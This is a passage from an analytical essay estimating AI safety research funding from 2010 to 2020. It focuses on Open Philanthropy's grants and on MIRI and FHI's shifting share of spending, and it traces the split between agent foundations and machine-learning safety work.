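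Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI despite "strong reservations" about MIRI's research. MIRI had submitted five recent results on agent foundations. Four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, reviewed four of the results, with two advisers on each. Eight outside academics also wrote reviews. Daniel Dewey, who had moved from FHI to Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and why it might matter.

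With one clear exception, the reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers thought the five results together were roughly what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They also doubted that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial. They thought the work especially unlikely to help if deep learning led within 20 years to transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution.

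There are reasons to discount the verdict. All four advisers had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the agenda for the rival machine-learning approach. Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest and had worked with MIRI, tended to be the most optimistic about it. MIRI had predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made real progress. The prediction came true, but it would also have come true if the research were weak.

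Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for work by newer staff, partly to judge what an additional researcher would contribute. The reviewer who wrote the annual charity comparisons thought this was a mistake, because good work from recent hires can hide a decline among longer-serving staff. The comparison to a graduate student therefore applies to a selection of MIRI's work that was partly determined by Open Philanthropy's request.

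Open Philanthropy rejected a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. It thought a case could be made for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million, and settled on $500,000 because its assessment was uncertain and few other people worked on the problem full time. It also wanted to support an unusual approach and recognise MIRI's early work on the problem of giving an AI the right values. Part of the money compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review.

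### The 2017 increase

The fifth result in the review was unpublished, and no outside academic read it. It became the *Logical Induction* paper, on how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has had time to prove or disprove them. The method treats the probabilities as market prices and requires that no trader using a feasible strategy can exploit them for unlimited profit.

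"Logical Induction" did more for MIRI's funding than the four results the academics had reviewed. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, an outstanding machine-learning researcher with an interest in AI safety reviewed the work very positively. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of comparable standing who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's research. In October 2017 it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, about a year before it had expected to reconsider the case in depth.

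Open Philanthropy remained sceptical on balance because its advisers had not adopted MIRI's view, but it now saw a stronger case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. It had also made several other AI grants since 2016, so a large one to MIRI no longer looked like an endorsement of agent foundations above everything else. A single anonymous review is weak evidence for a sevenfold increase in the total award, though the new grant covered three years, so the annual amount was only two and a half times as large.

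Open Philanthropy now aimed to supply about half of MIRI's annual budget. The charity reviewer objected that valuable work would go unfunded if other donors didn't step in, and that even if they did, MIRI would have to spend money on fundraising and the donors would have to spend time researching it. Some charities argued that such a policy effectively matched outside gifts dollar for dollar, but the reviewer saw strategic problems with that, presumably because each side has a reason to wait for the other to give. The reviewer also found it ironic that GiveWell, the charity from which Open Philanthropy grew, had criticised donation matching in 2011.

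The objection is strong if Open Philanthropy was confident that MIRI could use more money well, but in 2017 it wasn't. It also said of other grants that it often hesitated to provide too much of one organisation's funding. The reviewer shared some of that worry, writing in 2017 that the field shouldn't depend on one grant-maker. Nick Beckstead, who had worked at FHI, was the investigator for MIRI's 2016 and 2017 grants and FHI's 2018 award.

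From 2019, a committee set the size of MIRI's grants by combining its members' judgements. Open Philanthropy said it saw the basic pros and cons much as before, so the large 2020 grant isn't evidence that it had changed its mind about the research again.

### OpenAI, CSET and personal ties

Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended the often-quoted $30 million for OpenAI, paid as $10 million a year for three years. In return, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and helped oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money. It thought OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important if transformative AI arrived within 20 years.

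Only part of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, $10 million a year for three years, paid for safety work. Open Philanthropy later guessed that between 35% and 90% of the grant had effectively supported AI governance, which would leave $3 million to $19.5 million for all of OpenAI's other work.

The grant page also disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, who worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy, lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties don't show that the decision was bad, but they make it harder for an outsider to trust, especially since Open Philanthropy said it would be prohibitively difficult to explain its full thinking about the grant's size.

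MIRI's 2016 grant raised similar concerns. The charity reviewer called the disclosures on the grant's page "painful to read" and said one would hope that analysts and the people they assess don't live together or date each other's coworkers. A later copy of the page has no disclosures section. Open Philanthropy may have removed it after changing its policy on disclosing relationships. Naik discussed that policy change in August 2017.

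CSET is harder to classify than OpenAI. Open Philanthropy funds governance work that it thinks will reduce catastrophic risk from transformative AI, even when the people doing the work have other motives, and it gives CSET as an example. A definition of AI safety based on the funder's purpose could therefore include CSET. The main series leaves CSET out, which may be inconsistent, since it includes FLI's short-term projects because of their funder's aims. Including CSET would add $11 million a year from 2019.

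### From awards to yearly amounts

The simplest conversion divides each award into equal yearly payments, starting in the year of the award. For MIRI it works as follows.

1. The $500,000 of August 2016 was for one year, so all of it goes in 2016. MIRI (2016) announced it in September as support "over the coming year", and a division by months would put two thirds of it in 2017.
2. The $3.75 million of October 2017 becomes $1.25 million in each of 2017, 2018 and 2019.
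3. The $2.65 million of February 2019 would normally become two equal payments. Since MIRI expected $1.06 million in 2020, the conversion puts $1.59 million in 2019 and $1.06 million in 2020.
4. The $7.70 million of February 2020 becomes $3.85 million in 2020 and the same in 2021.

MIRI's own figures support counting a grant from the year it was awarded. In April 2020 MIRI expected $4.38 million a year from Open Philanthropy, which is half the sum of the new grant and the $1.06 million still due from the 2019 grant. That figure includes nothing from the 2017 award, so MIRI had probably received the last of that money by the end of 2019.

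Assigning FHI's grants to years takes more guesswork. The 2017 grant has no stated length, so all $2.0 million is counted in that year, even though more than half was for reserves. The 2018 award, divided over three years, comes to $4.08 million a year. The two 2020 grants also have no stated length, so their full $2.53 million is counted in 2020, which overstates that year's funding because a doctorate takes several years. Half of each year's total is counted as AI funding, in line with the estimated share of AI in FHI's work as a whole.

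| Year | To MIRI, $m | As part of MIRI's spending | To FHI, $m | AI half, $m |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2016 | 0.50 | 28% | – | – |
| 2017 | 1.25 | 59% | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 2018 | 1.25 | 34% | 4.08 | 2.04 |
| 2019 | 2.84 | 47% | 4.08 | 2.04 |
| 2020 | 4.91 | 64% | 6.61 | 3.30 |

Open Philanthropy planned to supply half of MIRI's budget, but its actual share varied. In 2018, MIRI's spending grew so fast that the fixed payment covered only a third of it. An extra grant in 2019 brought the share back to nearly half, and in 2020 it rose well above half.

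The conversion overestimates FHI's spending. It gives $14.8 million for 2018 to 2020, but FHI probably spent about $8.7 million in those years from all its funders. Much of the award went unspent while the university delayed hiring. FHI's figures in the table are best read as the money Open Philanthropy made available.

### The two institutes' part of the grants

The shares below use the listed grants, with half of FHI's money counted as AI.

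| Year | Awards, all | Awards, without OpenAI and CSET | Yearly payments, all | Yearly payments, without OpenAI and CSET |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2016 | 9% | 9% | 33% | 33% |
| 2017 | 13% | 66% | 16% | 58% |
| 2018 | 100% | 100% | 22% | 67% |
| 2019 | 5% | 100% | 18% | 75% |
| 2020 | 94% | 94% | 38% | 79% |
| 2015–2020 | 20% | 72% | 24% | 68% |

The yearly shares of awards are almost useless. The institutes' share was 100% in 2018, when FHI's award was the only one listed, and 5% in 2019, when CSET received its grant. Counting grants by yearly payment removes most of these jumps but raises the institutes' six-year share by only about four percentage points, from 20% ($23.0 million of $117.1 million) to 24% ($19.1 million of $80.3 million). The payment totals are lower because the later instalments for CSET and MIRI fall after 2020.

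The institutes' share of awards depends far more on whether the two largest grants are counted than on how grants are dated. Excluding only the OpenAI grant raises the share from 20% to 26%, and excluding only the CSET grant raises it to 37%. Neither grant was mainly for research on making advanced AI safe, so the higher figures better reflect who received Open Philanthropy's safety money.

Missing grants most affect the figures that exclude OpenAI and CSET. If the list lacks another $10 million in awards, all to other groups, the share without OpenAI and CSET falls from 72% to 55%, while the share with them falls only from 20% to 18%. A complete copy of the database would probably give a figure below 72%, perhaps far below.

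Open Philanthropy's grants covered different fractions of each group's spending, so none of these percentages measures the institutes' share of the field's funding. Open Philanthropy deliberately left part of MIRI's budget to other donors, and company safety teams relied mostly on their employers' money.

### Other totals from the same records

The careers charity 80,000 Hours made a widely cited estimate of 2019 spending on AI safety by effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* says the estimate used Open Philanthropy's database and came to about $40 million. In *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), 80,000 Hours calls its figures extremely rough and says it first made them in early 2020.

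80,000 Hours' $40 million total can't be the sum of the awards dated 2019, because CSET's grant alone was $55 million. The listed grants come to $27.5 million for 2019 when each is spread over its term. The remaining $12.5 million might have come from missing grants and other donors, or 80,000 Hours may have averaged awards over several years. If the $40 million is right, Open Philanthropy's payments to MIRI and for FHI's AI work were about 12% of the total that year. But the total probably includes OpenAI or CSET, so the 12% is a poor measure of their share of safety research funding.

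Stephen McAleese's totals, updated in January 2025, cover grants from Open Philanthropy and several smaller funders. He leaves out Open Philanthropy's gifts to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, to avoid counting the money again when the fund spends it. His chart dates each grant to the year of the award, so, as he points out, large multi-year grants make Open Philanthropy's yearly figures vary a lot.

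McAleese finds that Open Philanthropy had given about $336 million to AI safety. On its programme page, Open Philanthropy reported more than $450 million and 310 grants by early 2025. McAleese's average of $1.67 million per grant implies that he counted only about 200 grants. He uses a narrower definition, focused on risks from advanced AI, which could exclude much of the policy work. He also dates Open Philanthropy's founding to 2017, but leaving out the listed grants from 2015 and 2016 would explain less than $7 million of the gap.

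His figures do suggest that a list of large grants captures most of the money. Half of the grants he counted were below $257,000, so together they can't have exceeded about $26 million, or 8% of the total. The gaps in the list above therefore matter more for sizeable grants to universities and Ought than for small awards.

McAleese estimates company spending separately, by multiplying the size of each safety team by about twice the average salary. He assumes that DeepMind and OpenAI each had 5 to 20 safety researchers several years after 2020. That is hard to reconcile with a central estimate of 36 researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain in 2020, even allowing for people who had left. McAleese calls his estimate conservative, but it is some reason to prefer the lower half of the range for company spending.

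## Calculating the combined share year by year

MIRI and FHI accounted for about nine tenths of AI safety spending until 2014, three quarters of it in 2015 and a little under half in 2016. For 2018 to 2020 the central estimate is 31%, but the evidence is consistent with anything from 15% to 64%.

### The yearly figures

The table combines the earlier estimates, in millions of dollars. MIRI's spending comes from its tax returns on ProPublica. The shares use unrounded figures.

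| Year | MIRI | FHI, AI part | Everyone else | Total | Low | Central | High |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2010 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 64% | 88% | 100% |
| 2011 | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 71% | 91% | 100% |
| 2012 | 1.31 | 0.40 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 80% | 94% | 100% |
| 2013 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 76% | 92% | 100% |
| 2014 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 81% | 94% | 100% |
| 2015 | 1.65 | 0.69 | 0.8 | 3.1 | 59% | 75% | 97% |
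| 2016 | 1.76 | 0.75 | 2.9 | 5.4 | 38% | 46% | 63% |
| 2017 | 2.12 | 0.90 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 21% | 38% | 60% |
| 2018 | 3.66 | 1.3 | 11.0 | 15.9 | 16% | 31% | 57% |
| 2019 | 6.05 | 1.5 | 16.5 | 24.1 | 17% | 31% | 57% |
| 2020 | 7.72 | 1.5 | 20.6 | 29.9 | 15% | 31% | 64% |
| 2010–2020 | 27.5 | 8.4 | 57.3 | 93.2 | 21% | 39% | 67% |

The central share for 2012 is

$$\frac{1.31 + 0.40}{1.31 + 0.40 + 0.1} = \frac{1.71}{1.81} = 94\%,$$

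and for 2019 it is

$$\frac{6.05 + 1.5}{6.05 + 1.5 + 16.5} = \frac{7.55}{24.05} = 31\%.$$

The low column halves the fraction of FHI's work that concerns AI, subtracts MIRI's income from conferences and courses, and uses the highest estimate of everyone else's spending. For 2019 that gives $6.8 million out of $40.7 million, or 17%. The high column includes FHI's whole budget, leaves out company researchers, and sets everyone else's spending before 2015 to zero. The low column should also include verification and robustness work that safety organisations did for other reasons, but there is no figure for it, so even the low column may be slightly too high.

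The rise in the combined share from 88% in 2010 to 94% in 2014 comes only from assuming that everyone else spent $0.1 million every year while the two institutes grew. The fall after 2014 is real. MIRI and FHI together spent 60% more in 2016 than in 2014, but other organisations grew much faster.

It is less certain that the share stayed level after 2017. MIRI's spending more than doubled between 2018 and 2020, and the assumed growth in company safety teams, by half each year, happens to offset this. If company spending had stayed at its 2018 level, the institutes' share would have risen to 42% in 2020. With the low estimate of company spending in every year, the share rises from 41% in 2018 to 46% in 2020. The denominator omits some university spending, but adding $3 million of it in 2019 would lower that year's share only to 28%.

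### Checking the middle years

Farquhar's table for CEA gives shares similar to those in the main series, if MIRI did all the technical work at non-profits and FHI did all the AI strategy work. On that assumption, MIRI and FHI account for all of the $1.75 million spent in 2014, $2.58 million of the $3.28 million spent in 2015 (79%), and $3.34 million of the $6.56 million spent in 2016 (51%). The main series gives 94%, 75% and 46% for those years.

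Farquhar lists several groups besides FHI that worked on strategy: GCRI, a few FLI grantees and a team at Yale studying the global politics of AI. But he says most of the newer groups paid little or nothing in salaries. Removing GCRI's AI work lowers the 2016 share by only about one percentage point.

Farquhar's figure of $1.50 million for strategy in 2016 is a bigger problem, because it is twice what FHI probably spent on AI. If other groups spent the remaining $0.75 million, the institutes' share falls to 39%. If nobody spent it that year, which is more likely given how slowly SAIRC seems to have used its grant, the total also falls, and the share is 45%.

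The two series share sources, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Both use MIRI's tax returns, and the main series takes its 2015 company spending and most of its 2016 university spending from Farquhar, so the comparison mainly tests the estimate of FHI's AI work.

### How the definition produces a high early share

Before 2015, very few people outside MIRI and FHI said that their research aimed to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced AI, so requiring a stated aim excludes nearly everyone else, even if their work was valuable for safety. CEA's estimate has the same problem because it relied on asking a small community who belonged to it, and a survey like that will find that the community's main institutions do most of the work.

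A wider definition would count research on verification, robustness and similar subjects regardless of motive. Nobody has a spending total for such work in 2014, but even a small one would greatly reduce the institutes' share. Counting ten university researchers at $150,000 a year each would add $1.5 million to the total and lower the institutes' 2014 share from 94% to 49%. Counting a hundred would add $15 million and lower it to 9%.

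A hundred researchers is a plausible guess. ETO, an online source of data on emerging technology, uses a broad definition and counts 11,829 AI safety articles with at least one American author from 2019 to 2024, or nearly 2,000 a year. If the field produced a twentieth as many articles in 2014, and each researcher wrote one a year, there were about a hundred researchers in the United States alone. ETO puts the American articles at 21% of the world total, which implies roughly 56,000 articles worldwide over the same period. But Riedel and Deibel, who required a connection to the safety of transformative AI, found only about 360 papers and books from safety organisations from 2016 to 2020.

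The wider definition could reverse the trend. If related research had stayed at $15 million a year, the institutes' share would have risen from 9% in 2014 to 19% in 2019, because their own budgets grew so much. Related research would have needed to reach about $57 million by 2019 to hold their share at 9%. It may well have done so, given how fast machine learning was growing. But the main series counts only work with a stated safety aim, so its steep decline does not show that MIRI and FHI became a smaller part of all research useful for safety.

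### A second measure of concentration

The combined share treats two equal institutes in the same way as one large institute and one tiny one. Economists use another measure, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, to see how far a few firms dominate a market. It adds up the squares of every organisation's share:

$$H = \sum_i s_i^2.$$

If one organisation does everything, $H$ is 1. If $n$ organisations of equal size divide the work, $H$ is $1/n$, so $1/H$ can be read as the number of equal-sized organisations that would produce the same concentration. In Farquhar's figures for 2014, MIRI has 54% of the spending and FHI 46%, which gives

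$$H = 0.54^2 + 0.46^2 = 0.29 + 0.21 = 0.50.$$

That is the lowest value possible when only two organisations do all the work.

In the main series, $H$ falls from 0.63 in 2010 to 0.46 in 2014, although the combined share rises. In 2010 MIRI spent nearly nine times as much as FHI spent on AI, so the field was close to being a single organisation. By 2014 FHI's AI spending was about two thirds of MIRI's. There is therefore more reason to worry about dependence on one group's judgement in 2010 than in 2014, but the combined share would not show this.

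The index also reflects concentration among the other organisations. It is about 0.14 in 2016, equivalent to seven equal organisations. For 2019 the result depends on how the estimated $9.6 million was divided among DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain. An equal division gives 0.14 again, even though MIRI and FHI's combined share had fallen from 46% to 31%. If one company accounted for the whole amount, the index would be 0.24, equivalent to four equal organisations. The fall in the two institutes' share therefore doesn't mean that the money was spread more widely after 2016.

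### The share for the whole decade

From 2010 to 2020, MIRI and FHI spent $35.9 million of the $93.2 million total, or 39%. The simple average of their yearly shares is 65%. The two figures are so far apart because the cumulative share weights each year by how much the whole field spent:

$$S_{2010\text{–}2020} = \frac{\sum_t T_t S_t}{\sum_t T_t}.$$

About 75% of all the spending came in 2018 to 2020, and 7% came in 2010 to 2014. MIRI and FHI spent 93% of the money in those first five years. If other groups had spent all of that period's money instead, the two institutes' cumulative share would still be 32%. Correcting for inflation would hardly change this.

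MIRI and FHI's combined share of funding over the whole decade was 39%, but that figure doesn't represent individual years well. It is even less representative of 2010 to 2015, when people were deciding what AI safety research should be about and the combined share was 87%.

### Which choice matters most

The next table changes one choice at a time and leaves the others at their central values.

| Choice changed | 2012 | 2016 | 2019 |
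|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (central estimate) | 94% | 46% | 31% |
| FHI's AI fraction, from half the best estimate to 100% | 94–96% | 42–53% | 29–36% |
| MIRI's conferences and courses left out | 93% | – | – |
| Unrecorded spending elsewhere, from $0.3m to none | 85–100% | – | – |
| Company researchers, from the highest estimate to none | – | 42–57% | 18–52% |
| CSET included at $11m | – | – | 22% |

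In 2012 the guess about unrecorded spending matters most. FHI's AI fraction and MIRI's conferences make almost no difference.

The combined share for 2016 depends most on how companies are counted, and almost as much on the fraction of FHI's funding attributed to AI. That fraction could well be below one half in later years too. According to Open Philanthropy, the largest parts of its 2018 award to FHI were for a training programme, biosecurity research and the Governance of AI Program, and only the last of these was entirely about AI. Even so, varying the fraction across its whole plausible range changes the 2019 share by just seven percentage points.

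By 2019, company spending affects MIRI and FHI's combined share far more than anything else. Leaving it out raises the share by 21 percentage points, and using the highest estimate lowers it by 13. Someone studying charitable giving could reasonably define the total to exclude companies, while better records could settle how much companies spent. The share could be anywhere from a sixth to a half, depending on whether companies are counted and what they spent.

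Using awards would create a different kind of error. Counting half of the $12.25 million committed from FHI's 2018 award as its AI spending for that year, while still measuring everyone else by spending, raises the year's share from 31% to 47%, even though FHI did not do five times as much research. This mistake is easy to make when some groups' figures come from grant databases and others' come from accounts.

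### Money compared with citations

Riedel and Deibel offer a way to compare the institutes' spending with their publications. They counted citations to work that safety organisations produced from 2016 to 2020, separating technical research from "meta safety" (forecasting, governance and strategy). The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* generally credits an organisation when an author lists it as an affiliation or a paper acknowledges its funding. When several organisations qualify, they share the citations equally, however much each contributed.

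The 2020 edition of the annual charity comparisons ranks FHI first by a wide margin for non-technical work. For technical work, it ranks CHAI second and lists both MIRI and OpenAI as third, so MIRI may have been fourth.

The rankings bear little relation to spending. From 2016 to 2020, MIRI spent $21.3 million, 26% of the field's total. FHI spent about $6.0 million on AI and CHAI about $5.8 million, 7% each. CHAI's technical work received more citations than MIRI's, though CHAI spent roughly a quarter as much. GCRI ranked second for non-technical work despite spending less than $0.5 million on AI over the five years.

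Spending per citation would be a very bad guide for a donor comparing MIRI and CHAI, and it would be unfair to conclude from it that MIRI's money was wasted. MIRI stopped publishing most of its research in 2018, just as its spending rose sharply, and the citation count leaves out blog posts, where its researchers put much of what they did release. CHAI wrote its papers for mainstream machine-learning researchers, a far larger audience with many more papers in which to cite them. Riedel and Deibel warn that papers on the border of AI safety, such as those on interpretability or autonomous vehicles, can dominate the citation counts because they attract wider interest. They also say that MIRI's unusual way of funding and producing research calls for particular care.

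More generally, citations are an imperfect measure of a paper's usefulness, because a paper can also attract them by being controversial or by being the standard one to mention in an introduction. Riedel and Deibel compare relying on citations to judging topics by how much people discuss them on Twitter. The listed year can also be later than the year a paper became available. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a decision theory paper co-written by MIRI's Nate Soares, was available by 2017 but appears under 2020, when a journal published it.

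The count's most serious limitation for the history of the two institutes is that it starts in 2016. It leaves out *Superintelligence* and MIRI's research agenda, both from 2014, and every other work from the years when MIRI and FHI had nearly all the money. It can show that the institutes remained prominent after their share of the spending fell below half, but not how much their earlier work influenced others.

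The database gives another reason to suspect that the spending series misses some research. Safety organisations produced 73 of the 92 technical papers it lists for 2019 and 50 of the 82 for 2020, so the share from people outside those organisations rose from 21% to 39%. Some of these people had FLI grants, but others were probably on ordinary university salaries. The rise may be exaggerated, because Riedel and Deibel could not explain the drop in papers from safety organisations in 2020 and thought their list might be incomplete.

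### From a share of funding to influence

MIRI and FHI's early share was high because they had almost no funded competitors. Before 2015, everyone else spent at most $0.3 million a year on work with a stated aim of reducing AI risk, enough for about two university researchers. Someone who wanted a full-time job studying the problem had few other places to apply. The people who chose the staff and projects at the two institutes therefore decided most of what the field's paid researchers worked on.

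It is harder to show that later researchers adopted those priorities. Funding is a particularly poor measure of FHI's influence because so much depended on Nick Bostrom. In 2017 Open Philanthropy wrote that a substantial fraction of FHI's most important work seemed to be due to him. It expected additional money to have sharply diminishing returns because his own work was already funded and he gave junior researchers relatively little guidance.

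An institute could also reach important people without spending much. In January 2011 FHI held a conference on machine intelligence where Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the new company DeepMind, gave a talk. Sandberg says an early manuscript of *Superintelligence* circulated among the participants. FHI spent only about $0.1 million on AI that year, a ninth of MIRI's total spending, yet it was presenting its ideas to people who would soon run a leading AI company. Hassabis may already have held similar views, so his attendance doesn't prove that FHI changed his mind.

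An institute's influence can grow while its share of spending falls. According to CEA, several key researchers had moved from MIRI, FHI and FLI's projects to DeepMind and OpenAI by early 2017. Each move from MIRI or FHI reduced the two institutes' share of spending, but the researchers presumably kept their research interests. Sandberg describes FHI's usual approach as finding a neglected topic, showing that progress was possible and leaving it to others once it was established. By that standard, FHI had hoped that other organisations would take over most of the field, as they did.

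MIRI's case shows that an organization can have a large budget without persuading other researchers. Farquhar called MIRI's technical agenda the largest coherent research project in the field at the start of 2017, but in the same estimate he recommended developing more senior researchers to pursue *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and other agendas. Open Philanthropy became MIRI's largest supporter while its own technical advisers remained unconvinced by MIRI's approach. Donors may also have funded MIRI because they already shared its priorities. If so, its budget partly resulted from influence its founders had gained by writing online.

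A direct test of the institutes' influence would be to find out where researchers who entered the field after 2015 trained, what first persuaded them to work on AI safety and where they got their research questions. If most traced their questions to MIRI or FHI, the institutes' influence would have lasted after they stopped receiving most of the funding. If most of these researchers had instead brought their questions from machine learning, the institutes' 94% share in 2014 would have had much less effect on what came later.

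## Dating the point at which machine-learning safety overtook agent foundations

Machine-learning safety received more money than agent foundations from 2016 onwards if spending on company researchers is included. For charitable money alone, the date depends on one grant to OpenAI and on how one classifies MIRI's work after 2017. By some counts, machine-learning safety had not taken a lasting lead by 2020.

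### Sorting money by kind of research

The easiest method is to give each organisation a single label. In Farquhar's table for CEA, this means counting the non-profit row, which is nearly all MIRI, as agent foundations, and the university and company rows as machine-learning safety. These labels are close to accurate for 2014, when MIRI was following one technical agenda that put little emphasis on deep learning, the training of large neural networks. They are less accurate for later years.

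It is better to sort researchers' time by topic than by employer, and to divide overheads in the same proportions. Strategy, ethics and outreach count as neither agent foundations nor machine-learning safety.

Some work is still hard to classify. In 2019 Vanessa Kosoy, a MIRI research associate, presented a paper on "delegative reinforcement learning" at a workshop of a large machine-learning conference. Despite the venue, the paper belongs with agent foundations because its aim was a general theory of learning agents. MIRI's *2017 in Review* (2018) also lists Kosoy's earlier work on delegation under "robust delegation", one of the four parts of its agent foundations agenda.

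Most of FHI's AI work was strategy, which was neither machine-learning safety nor agent foundations. FHI also had a technical group, which cost about $0.4 million in 2016 if FHI's four research areas were of equal size. Some of that money went to work on learning systems. MIRI (2016) listed Stuart Armstrong, whose salary FHI paid, among the people it expected to make progress on its machine-learning problems that year. The calculation below leaves FHI out of both fields, so it slightly understates funding for machine-learning safety.

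### MIRI's machine-learning agenda

In May 2016, MIRI announced a second research agenda, on what would happen if techniques like current machine learning produced an AI as generally capable as a person (MIRI 2016). Three people, half the research team, planned to spend most of their time on it for at least a year.

One of the agenda's eight problems was to build a classifier that flags cases its training data leave ambiguous. If every photograph of a tank was taken on a cloudy day and every other photograph on a sunny day, the data don't show whether to classify by tanks or by weather, so the classifier should refer a photograph of a tank in sunshine to its operators. Another problem was to build a system that produces typical new examples of a concept rather than extreme ones. A system asked to make burritos as cheaply as possible, for instance, will tend to make tiny ones. Most of the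 work was theoretical, but it concerned learning systems, so it counts as machine-learning safety even though MIRI was doing it.

By late July the plan covered the whole institute. In *New paper* (2016), which introduced the full agenda, MIRI promised to spend "about half of our time" on it. If MIRI began putting half its effort into the new agenda in May, that work accounted for a third of the 2016 budget, or $0.6 million. If it began doing so at the end of July, the share was about a fifth.

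The change may not have happened on that scale. The donor who wrote the annual charity comparisons had thought the move was a mistake, because mainstream researchers were better placed to do such work and few people outside MIRI would work on agent foundations. A year later, the same donor found that MIRI's published research had shifted less than expected and was still mostly on agent foundations.

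MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* rates the organization's progress over the previous year on a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). Error tolerance and value specification, the categories that held most of the machine-learning work, scored 1 and 2, below the predicted 3 for both. Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction, which belong to agent foundations, scored 5.

But publications and progress scores don't measure spending, because researchers can be paid to work on a hard problem for a year and have little to show for it. MIRI's announced plan to divide its researchers' time in half is therefore better evidence of spending than the papers are, though MIRI never reported how they actually divided it.

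During 2017 MIRI reduced its work on the agenda, having found the agenda's problems less obviously tractable than the other problems it was studying. The researchers who had been working on the agenda left on good terms, and their departure was the main reason MIRI spent less than it had projected that year.

### The programme that began in 2017

Early in 2017 MIRI started a different programme, which soon became its largest. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, gave the main public account of it in November 2018, in *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018). He wrote that the programme aimed to find new foundations for optimisation that people could understand and direct from the start. These would be an alternative to gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, which adjusts a network's settings a little at a time to reduce its errors. MIRI's researchers built software to test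 their intuitions, much of it in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic.

That description rules out classifying the programme as machine-learning safety. The programme did not study the systems that mainstream researchers build, and Soares expected that even major progress on making those systems more robust would leave them too opaque to align. He also warned that MIRI's new algorithms would not be classifying pictures of cats any time soon. MIRI's job advertisements mentioned "engineers" and "experiments", but that does not justify counting its budget as machine-learning safety funding.

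It is less clear whether the new work was agent foundations. Soares's description supports counting it, since he calls it "quite contiguous with our Agent-Foundations-style research" and says it attacks the same sort of problem from new angles. Both aimed at what he calls deconfusion, which means becoming able to think about a subject without talking nonsense. His example is infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 but need not confuse a good student today. He also found a solution to an early version of one of the agent foundations problems while working mainly on the new programme.

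MIRI's posts, however, consistently use the name "agent foundations" for something else. MIRI (2017) said in a fundraising post that it was exploring new directions "while also continuing to push on our agent foundations agenda". MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) reports that agent foundations remained a priority "in parallel", and names "Embedded Agency" as that year's biggest publication on the subject. "Embedded Agency" treats the agenda's problems as parts of one difficulty: nobody knows how to describe good reasoning by an agent that is part of the world it reasons about.

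Agent foundations here means mathematical research on how an agent should reason and decide. The new programme mostly falls outside that definition, though it shared agent foundations' motives and some of its people. A strict count leaves it out of both agent foundations and machine-learning safety. Counting it as agent foundations is defensible if the question is when machine-learning safety overtook the kind of research that only MIRI would fund.

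### Research that outsiders could not see

In its 2018 update, MIRI also announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". It would keep results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. MIRI had been moving towards this since early 2017, when it said that its exploratory work would stay private at least until late that year.

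One reason was the risk of helping people build more powerful AI. Soares compared two kinds of discovery. Interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers, makes computations more trustworthy but not faster, and publishing a safety idea like that would do no harm. But probability theory was central to the discovery of modern machine learning, which nobody could have predicted from the theory alone. He thought it was very hard to tell in advance which kind MIRI would discover.

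The other reasons were practical. Researchers told Soares that they thought more freely when they knew their discussions would stay private, and explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time. Soares accepted that the policy had substantial drawbacks. It would make recruitment and collaboration harder, and donors would struggle to judge whether the work was worth supporting.

Anyone trying to classify MIRI's spending faces the same problem as its donors. Its papers show roughly where the money went up to 2016, but after that they may mislead. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) warns that its public work was unrepresentative of its research overall. That year the public work included two new mathematical frameworks for agents, Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism. Someone sorting the budget by publications would conclude that MIRI still worked mainly on agent foundations, although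 its largest effort was in other research that nobody outside MIRI could read.

The same post reported that the programme had made too little progress. Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether to blame their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Some of the staff left, some tried to rescue the research and others moved on to different experiments. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) describes this as scaling back. The failure does not change what MIRI had already spent, and the announcement came too late in 2020 to affect that year's accounts much.

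The statement concerned MIRI's 2017 programme and did not mark the end of its work on agent foundations. It listed Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism as the year's most interesting public results. MIRI was not converting to machine-learning safety either, and its research leaders remained pessimistic about most of the approaches popular elsewhere.

### High and low estimates for agent foundations

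The high estimate counts all of MIRI's spending, while the low estimate counts only spending on work that MIRI itself called agent foundations. MIRI never published that breakdown, so it has to be estimated from the number of researchers.

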